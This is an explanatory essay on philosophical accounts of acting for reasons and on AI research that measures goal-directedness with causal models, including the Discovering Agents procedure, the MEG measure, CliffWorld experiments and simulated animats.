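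For the Mentalist, Ashwin's reason for buying lilies depends on his state of mind. If he acts on the belief that Sarah likes them, then her liking them is his reason. What he believes justifies the purchase, rather than the fact that he believes it, but this justification explains what he did only because he believes it.

For the Teleologist, whether a fact is the agent's reason depends on how the action works. Sarah's liking lilies is Ashwin's reason if the process that produces his action is suited to cheering her up only on condition that she likes lilies. Some Teleologists, such as Millikan, base this on how similar actions succeeded in the past, whereas Stout bases it on what the process is suited to bring about.

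One might hope to settle the matter by finding a case in which the two sides list different reasons, but Butterfill shows that they can agree every time. Each can draw the other's starting point as a conclusion:

| | The Mentalist | The Teleologist |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Ashwin acts on the belief that Sarah likes lilies | Ashwin's action normally succeeds only if Sarah likes lilies |
| Infers | Her liking lilies is his reason | Her liking lilies is his reason |
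| Then infers | His action normally succeeds only if she likes lilies | He acts on the belief that she likes lilies |

Teleologists and Mentalists differ only about which of these facts explains the others, but the difference affects how they can define belief. A Teleologist can define it by the actions it leads to, as Stout does. A Mentalist who did the same would be arguing in a circle, because she has already used belief to say which reasons an action has.

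Butterfill then argues that the Mentalist needs more than belief. As Richard's favours showed, people can act on a belief even when what they believe is not their reason for acting. It is their reason only if they see how it counts for or against the action. The Mentalist's theory therefore applies only to people who are aware of their reasons *as* reasons.

People often act without this awareness. Butterfill imagines that Ayesha surprises herself by kissing Tom to console him. She knows what the kiss is for, but not why it should console him, which might be because of the softness of her lips or the show of solidarity. Once she works it out, she keeps kissing him, now partly because she sees why it makes sense. Butterfill concludes that there are two kinds of purposive action. Actions like her first kiss happen because they are in fact reasonable, and the Teleologist explains them correctly.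 The later kisses happen because she finds them reasonable, and explaining them requires the Mentalist's account.

### Rats and reckless drivers

Butterfill argues that purposive action doesn't always require awareness of reasons, based partly on a simplified account of a devaluation test by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. A rat learned to press a lever for sugar solution, and illness then gave it an aversion to the solution. When it returned to the lever, it pressed as vigorously as a rat that still liked sugar, and stopped only after some of the solution had arrived and the rat had avoided it. Butterfill argues that if pressing depended on a simple association with something the rat now disliked, the rat should have pressed less from the start. He thinks the rat still wanted the solution until it met it again and discovered its aversion. Since rats presumably don't reflect on their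 reasons, purposive action doesn't require such reflection.

This example is weaker than it looks because a rat that presses out of habit would also carry on after the reward had lost its value, so the argument depends heavily on how suddenly this one stopped. Butterfill notes that Dickinson and Balleine allow that a more sophisticated theory of association might explain the result. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiments, by contrast, pressed less before any press had brought them the food again. Both results could be right if those earlier rats had had a chance to discover their dislike, for example by tasting the food again during the aversion training. In any case, the 1981 result seems better evidence for Butterfill's conclusion, because a simple habit can't explain it.

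Butterfill also has a reply that doesn't depend on how rats behave. On the standard view, behaviour is purposive if having a goal could lead the agent to do any of several things, and normally leads it to do the most appropriate one. This view doesn't require the agent to think about why that action is appropriate. A Mentalist could add that requirement, but would need a reason for it other than saving the theory.

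Butterfill's example of an action that does need the Mentalist's explanation is a driver who overtakes recklessly to impress Ayesha, knowing that it won't. The Teleologist can't count Ayesha's dislike of bad driving among the driver's reasons, yet the overtaking is irrational because he knows about it. Butterfill compares judging such an action to judging a shot at a rabbit. One can ask whether the rabbit was big enough for dinner or had good fur, but the basic question is whether the hunter hit the one he aimed at. In the same way, people can aim to act on particular considerations, and we should then judge their actions by those considerations.

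The driver example shows that awareness of reasons affects how we should assess an action, but it is less clear that this awareness makes the action one of a different kind. Once Ayesha knows that solidarity is what consoles Tom, she can write him a letter when he is away. Her consoling then responds to more facts than before, but it may be the same process with better information. Butterfill suggests that the apparently endless dispute between the two sides is circumstantial evidence that they are talking about different things. But philosophers have also failed to settle plenty of disputes about a single thing, so this evidence is weak.

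### More than one sort of reason

In a more recent defence of pluralism, *Pluralism about practical reasons and reason explanations*, Glock and Schmidt (2021) agree with Stout that reasons are usually not mental states. They discuss Derek Parfit's example of a hotel guest who sees smoke coming from under her door and jumps out of the window, reasonably but wrongly thinking that the hotel is on fire. If reasons have to be facts, the fire can't be her reason, because there is no fire. Glock and Schmidt also allow possible facts as reasons, so her reason is that there is a fire, even though there isn't one. Likewise, the man's reason for going to the kitchen is that there is a banana there.

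Dancy had already defended a similar view, on which the referee blows the whistle because 90 minutes have passed, *as he believes*. Stout finds it extraordinary that something false could explain an action. He thinks the view sounds plausible only because "his reason" can mean "what he took the reason to be". Stout seems right about what produces the activity, since a banana that isn't there can't make anyone walk anywhere, although the thought of it can.

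Glock and Schmidt also argue that goals are reasons. A woman asked for her reason for running to the bus stop can answer "catching the bus", which is neither a fact nor obviously a possible fact. They support this with the example of Dilara, who has no trouble refusing favours and whose goal is to say no to Jack. Her goal differs from the goal of bringing it about that one says no, which a timid man might pursue by giving himself a pep talk.

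Maria Alvarez objects that if goals were reasons, a dog digging for a bone would be acting for a reason, which is controversial. Glock and Schmidt accept that the dog acts for a reason. John Hyman requires a reason to be something that explains, and one could add that the fact that the woman has the goal, rather than the goal itself, explains her running. This seems the strongest objection. Glock and Schmidt answer that a goal can explain an action if the agent really has it, and that a motivating reason only has to carry weight with the agent. With the second answer they keep their view of reasons, but give up the claim that everything that motivates someone also explains what they do.

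Glock and Schmidt also doubt that every explanation of an action by reasons mentions an end. Julie's daycare centre has a rule that children put their shoes in the cabinet. She would rather drop hers on the floor, but she puts them away because she ought to. A defender of ends can say that her goal is to follow the rule. Glock and Schmidt object that she doesn't think about it this way, since she is persuaded by the rule, not by the attraction of obeying it. They add that, in one study, three-year-olds predicted behaviour better from rules than from mental states. But they accept that people's explanations of behaviour may have little to do with what produces it, so the study is better evidence of how children understand behaviour like Julie's than of what causes it.

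Even if they are right about her, putting the shoes away has an end in a modest sense. If the cabinet has moved to the other side of the room, she carries the shoes there. The rule explains why she has that end, which needn't be anything she wants for itself.

### Grasping the means as a means

Whether an agent must grasp the means as a means in order to aim at an end depends on what grasping involves. The man on his way to the kitchen has outdated information about where the banana is, and he could also give that information as his reason for going there. An infant crawling after the same banana may have the information but be unable to think of it as a reason for going that way.

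Richard seems to show that acting on information isn't enough for aiming at an end. A simple explanation is that his information changes his conduct in the wrong direction. If he learned that his subordinate was poor, he would presumably stop doing her favours just when, as he sees it, they might start to work. This is simpler than concluding that aiming requires seeing one's information as favouring what one does, which Richard doesn't. If the infant sees someone carry the banana into the bedroom, it turns round and crawls there, and it doesn't have to reflect on anything for its information to guide it the right way.

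So aiming doesn't require awareness of reasons as reasons. Such awareness makes an agent more adaptable, because someone who knows *why* a means works can often find a substitute when it stops working. Ayesha can write her letter only because she knows what was consoling about the kiss. Agents differ in how much of this understanding they have, and many animals and people pursue ends with very little of it.

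Because agents can be mistaken, the constitutive connection has to be described differently, whichever side is right about belief. A process that aims at an end produces what would serve that end if its information were correct, which isn't always what does serve it. It also normally uses what it finds along the way to correct that information. Without this correction, the man's walk would follow his memory of the kitchen and have little to do with where any banana is. If he saw the empty bowl and went back to his chair satisfied, we would doubt that he had wanted a banana. If he swears and starts opening cupboards, he clearly wanted one, even though he was wrong about the bowl.

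## Measuring goal-directedness in causal models

A man going to the kitchen for a banana would turn back if he found one in his pocket. Most accounts of aiming rely partly on claims like this about what a system would do, and since 2022 artificial intelligence researchers have used causal models to make such claims precise enough to test. Their main examples are mice looking for cheese, but they are motivated by the concern that a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal might be dangerous.

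### Variables, arrows and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. One variable is whether the sprinkler is on, another is how green the grass is, and an arrow runs from the first to the second. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Switching the sprinkler on makes the grass greener, but dyeing the grass green doesn't switch the sprinkler on.

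Representing purpose requires a second layer of *mechanism variables*, which describe how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's policy, his rule for when to water. The grass's mechanism is how the grass responds to water. If someone replaces the lawn with grass that needs less water, Mr Jones will probably water it less. So an arrow in the second layer runs from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's, opposite to the arrow in the first layer. Nothing acts backwards in time here, just as nothing does when someone digs for water.

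### Adapting to what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size blocks a pipe as well as anything could, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

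Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chooses with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left once it has had a chance to find out. It should also switch if the ice gets so slippery that $p$ falls to 0.25, because it will then usually end up on the side it didn't choose. Hershberger's looking-glass alley made a similar change, and most of his chicks failed to switch.

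The procedure for finding agents works like this:

1. Hold every variable fixed except one, then change one of the fixed ones. If the free variable responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair, including the mechanism variables.
2. Take an arrow from some variable's mechanism to a policy. Stop that variable from affecting anything further, and check that the policy still responds to its mechanism.
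3. Stop the system's own choice from affecting anything, and check that the policy no longer responds.
4. If the arrow passes both checks, label the choice a decision and the other variable an end of that decision.

The arrow from getting the cheese passes both checks. The arrow from the mouse's position fails the check in step 2, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position made no difference to getting cheese. The procedure therefore identifies getting the cheese as the end and being in the right square as only a means. Step 3 deals with cases like the barely conscious swimmer, whose course would follow the current even if that course made no difference to reaching land.

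Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best available policy in every situation, and the experimenter must be able to change each mechanism in any way. Agents must also have different goals, or the procedure can treat a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent. Under weaker assumptions, it still finds decisions but may also find some that aren't there. Real mice don't always choose the best policy, so the procedure's result for them is evidence rather than proof.

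The procedure also checks only whether a policy changes, so by itself it does not exclude dependence that works against an end. A mouse that switched to the worse side every time would produce the same arrows, and only the assumption that agents choose well rules out such a mouse.

### The system or the process that made it

Suppose someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent under this definition. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, when a program is trained by reward, they count the training process as an agent, but usually not the trained policy, because the policy no longer changes. They consider it an important insight that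 simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The condition about proximate explanation gives a different result for the combined system once its designers have left, as it did for the heating system after its programmer left. If the creation process counted, the bird that flies south when the days shorten would also have an end, since selection would have produced a different rule if flying south had been useless. MacDermott and colleagues explicitly include this kind of adaptation, such as a species evolving warmer fur, as well as the kind shown by a person who puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how fast a system adapts, which would at least distinguish the two.

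Speed matters for a single animal too. In one reading of the mouse example, the mouse plays the same game many times, and the experimenter leaves the change in place throughout and examines the mouse's policy only after learning has settled. A rat whose habit fades slowly would then also pass the test, as with contingency degradation. To exclude such a rat, the experimenter has to examine its policy soon after it has had enough evidence, but the definition doesn't specify a time.

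A further difficulty is that testing what a system would do can change the system. This problem is familiar from attempts to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen under certain conditions, and Tugby notes close parallels between those definitions and defining goal-directedness this way. A glass is fragile even if someone is standing by to harden it the moment anything strikes it. Likewise, a mouse might be after the cheese but so timid that it would freeze if anybody touched the ice. And a thermostat whose owner was always ready to rewire it would adapt to a cooler, though it works exactly like the one next door. We could require the system's inner workings to stay the same during the test, but learning changes them too, so we would also need Stout's distinction between a mechanism that improves and a new one that replaces it.

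### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers later turned Dennett's predictive test for goals into a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. The measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it is pursuing a given end.

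This requires a prediction for agents that pursue an end imperfectly. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches that level while otherwise being as random as possible, since this adds the fewest further assumptions. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. The formula, with slightly simpler symbols than theirs, is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

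- $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ gives each outcome a number for how well it serves the end.
- $\Pi_U$ is the set of as-random-as-possible policies, one or more for each level of success, and $\pi^*$ is any one of them.
- $D$ is a decision, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information the system has when it decides. The first logarithm is higher the more likely $\pi^*$ made the choice that the system actually took.
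- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options, so the second logarithm is the score for guessing at random.
- $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over what the system really does, the sum adds up its decisions, and the maximum selects whichever $\pi^*$ predicts best.

In their example there is no ice, and the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. It moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth $+1$ and missing it $-1$. The as-random-as-possible policies then have the form

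$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably the policy pursues the cheese. The best predictor of this mouse also gives 0.8, which makes $\beta = \ln 2$. Its average score is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$, while random guessing scores $\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

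| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG | MEG with a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

A mouse that moves at random scores zero, but one that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. For a single choice like this, MEG is the amount of information the mouse's turn gives about where the cheese is, as with the follower and the contrary mover at the fork. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that the measure is about how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. In a footnote, they suggest making the score negative for any policy that does worse than random, as in the last column.

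*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a later measure that can be negative by definition. It compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use, 0 means random performance, and a negative score means worse than random. Someone whose hands shake badly but who does everything they can to drink from a glass could score 1 and still spill most of the water.

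### What the experiments found

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. A program has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal, and loses 10 for each cliff square it enters and 1 for every other square. Each time the program moves, there is a 30 per cent chance that wind also carries it one square towards the cliff.

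In one experiment, the program made some of its moves at random and otherwise played well. Its MEG for the points was 2.4 when a tenth of its moves were random, 0.20 when half were, and close to zero when most were. In the other experiment, the program played as well as possible while the goal grew from one square to four. Its MEG was 37.8 for one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four.

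MacDermott and colleagues explain the general fall by saying that when more policies do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence of trying. This doesn't explain the small rise at the end. They also measured MEG without specifying an end, by searching for whatever end best predicted the moves. This gave scores between 32.1 and 35.4 for all four sizes, because the program always headed for the nearest part of the goal and so seemed to be aiming at only those squares. The search can miss the best answer, which is probably why it gave 34.3 for the one-square goal when using the real points gave 37.8.

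MEG is therefore better as evidence that something has a goal than as a measure of how strongly it pursues one. A man isn't aiming at a banana any less because bananas are easy to reach. The large difference between 37.8 and 2.4 also suggests that clumsiness lowers MEG a great deal. The as-random-as-possible policies seldom make serious mistakes, whereas a program that moves at random a tenth of the time is as likely to step towards the cliff on those moves as in any other direction.

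### Where the measures miss the three conditions

MEG can also give a fairly high score to something with no end at all, such as the shed door that jams in the damp. Suppose half of all nights are damp and thieves come only on those nights. If the end is keeping thieves out, the best predictor has the door always jam on damp nights and jam at random on dry ones, when jamming makes no difference. It predicts the door perfectly half the time and no better than chance otherwise, so the door scores 0.35, half the maximum. If the thieves switch to dry nights, the door lets them all in but still scores 0.35, because it now does as badly as possible on the nights that matter. Adding the sign changes the second score to −0.35 but leaves the first unchanged.

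MacDermott and colleagues recognise the general problem that MEG measures how well an end predicts behaviour only in current conditions. They suggest that also measuring it after interventions, following *Discovering Agents*, might separate real ends from ones that merely happen to fit, but they leave this to future work. A signed score that stayed high after many interventions would come much closer to satisfying the conditions about proximate causes and direction.

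MEG would still have trouble telling means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, MEG is at least as high for the step as for the outcome. For example, if a woman's digging affects whether she drinks only through the depth of the hole, she scores at least as high for making a deep hole as for drinking. The 2022 procedure handles this better, because it checks whether she would keep adapting her digging if deep holes stopped producing water.

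Neither method checks whether the system has a faculty whose function is to supply information. In a diagram for MEG, an arrow into a decision means that the system has information when it acts, but the same arrow could stand for a prospector's eyesight or for the pull of ore on his magnetised boots. The 2022 procedure requires changes that the system can respond to, but the response can come about by any route. The procedure would probably count the imaginary plant that sends out roots at random and loses the ones that stay dry, at least in a model containing only the roots and the water they collect. The pattern of roots would follow the water if someone moved it, but not if no root could take water in, yet nothing in the plant registers where the water is.

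### The animats

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, denies that behaviour alone can reveal whether a system has goals. Her *animats* are simulated organisms that have to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide as they fall one at a time. Each has a brain of at most eight elements: two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. Fifty populations started with no connections in their brains and evolved separately for 60,000 generations, with selection for catching and avoiding the right blocks.

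Thirteen populations evolved animats that never made a mistake. In six of these, the animats' brains had feedback loops, while in the other seven, signals ran only one way, from the sensors to the motors. Albantakis argues that only a brain with loops can form a single thing distinct from its surroundings. A one-way brain is a cascade of switches, and any boundary an observer draws around it is arbitrary. If a goal has to matter to the system itself, the system must first exist as a distinct thing. She claims only that the animats with loops meet this one requirement for having goals, not that they have them.

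The experiment shows that animats with very different wiring can do a task equally well. The claim that goals require loops comes from integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, not from the animats' behavior. Albantakis accepts that a one-way network with enough elements could in principle perform any task. Such a network could find new routes to a bowl of milk as well as the Blob does, and on an account like Stout's, it would seem to have the milk as its goal.

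There is a simpler reason to doubt that either kind of animat aims at small blocks. If the experimenter began to reward catching large blocks instead, no animat would change its behavior within its lifetime. Only later generations would behave differently, so both kinds fail the adaptation test unless evolution counts as part of the system.

Her warning about information is more useful here. An experimenter can often read facts about the surroundings from the state of a brain, but this doesn't show that the brain uses them. Larger animats in a similar task carried only about 0.6 bits about their surroundings beyond what their sensors registered at the time. The condition about faculties likewise requires information to be available to the rest of the system, not just to someone studying it. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*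 (2026) also warns that behaviour can mislead, and argues that anyone who infers agency from behaviour alone has in effect defined agency as behaviour.

### Whether goals depend on the observer's frame

Looking inside a system may not settle the matter either, if the answer depends on how one describes it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices that they regard as arbitrary. They begin with a definition from 2009 by Barandiaran and others, which they divide into four requirements, and argue that each depends on such a choice:

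- An agent needs a boundary, but a person holding a stick could reasonably include the stick or leave it out.
- It must be the source of its actions, but in a causal model this depends on which variables the modeller included.
- It must have a goal, but even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be understood as having the goal of setting it to 20°.
- It must adapt, but a fixed rule from inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in the output counts, and not if only a change in the rule does.

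Their point about variables comes from Kenton and colleagues, who describe a learning program with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the reward. In a model that includes both parts, the procedure finds two agents, an actor that follows the critic's advice and a critic that tries to predict accurately. In a coarser model, it finds one agent with an incentive to influence the reward. MacDermott and colleagues add that the 2022 definition doesn't determine what counts as a mechanism. One can model the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. MEG has a similar weakness, because any system without randomness gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as its "end".

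A realist, who thinks a process's aim is a fact about the process, can accept much of this. A company can aim at profit while its accountant aims at correct books, since these descriptions concern different things. And the mouse would start choosing left on slippery ice whether a modeller treats the ice as a circumstance or as a mechanism.

The broken thermostat is a better test of the disagreement. It would set the room to 20° whatever that led to, so a realist can say that it has no goal. Abel and colleagues could answer that this criterion for having a goal is itself part of a frame. But then frame-dependence seems to mean only that the answer depends on what we mean by "goal", just as whether a whale is a fish depends on what we mean by "fish". Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but if some ways of choosing are better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary.

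Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a system fits the model someone uses to describe it. Several of their arguments concern MEG. One is that if there is no cheese, every path is equally good, so MEG can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. This is the problem of absent ends that troubled feedback accounts, and MEG has it too, since both mice score zero. But MacDermott and colleagues say a low score may mean only a lack of evidence. Watching the same mouse in a room with cheese would soon provide more.

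In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, two mice decide at the same moment, each observing the other's decision. This puts a loop in the diagram, which MEG doesn't allow. But if the mice decide at the same moment, neither can see what the other has decided, so the loop may come from how the case is described. They argue more convincingly that the calculations quickly become unmanageable when each animal has to predict what the other expects.

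They also ask how to tell whether the mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. An experimenter can settle some of these questions by intervening, such as by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse first. If no possible intervention would distinguish two ends, there may be no fact about which one the mouse has, but there could still be a fact about whether it wants food or warmth.

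Examining a network's internals doesn't always reveal its goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks don't encode goals directly. However, the weights determine how a network sorts, so running it on a few examples of each task would presumably reveal which it had learned. The experiment is therefore better evidence that goals are hard to read from raw weights than that the weights don't encode them.

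### Ends that the system sets for itself

Other researchers look for a frame that the system itself provides. Barandiaran and Rama find one in self-maintenance, even though Abel and colleagues start from Barandiaran's earlier definition. *A Matter of Time* (2026) similarly holds that someone outside a machine usually specifies its goal in advance, whereas a living thing's most basic goal, to become and remain viable, comes from its own organisation. The paper doesn't treat this as enough for agency in a strong sense.

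Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, focus on survival goals such as getting enough nutrition to the body's tissues. An action directed at such a goal has to happen when the body requires it and not at other times, which gives a standard the action can fail to meet. According to the paper, a *marker* for the goal, rather than the goal itself, starts and stops these actions. For example, a thirsty animal stops drinking well before the water has reached its tissues, so something else must signal that it has drunk enough.

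This fits the condition about faculties, since a marker is useful only to something that can register it, and it allows for mistakes when the marker or the goal is present without the other. It also gives a realist a principled way to choose variables for a causal model of drinking, namely what the body needs and whatever signals that need. But many ends have nothing to do with staying alive. A climber who takes a harder route to a summit is aiming at something her body would be safer without, and facts about what keeps her alive give us no reason to include the summit in the model.
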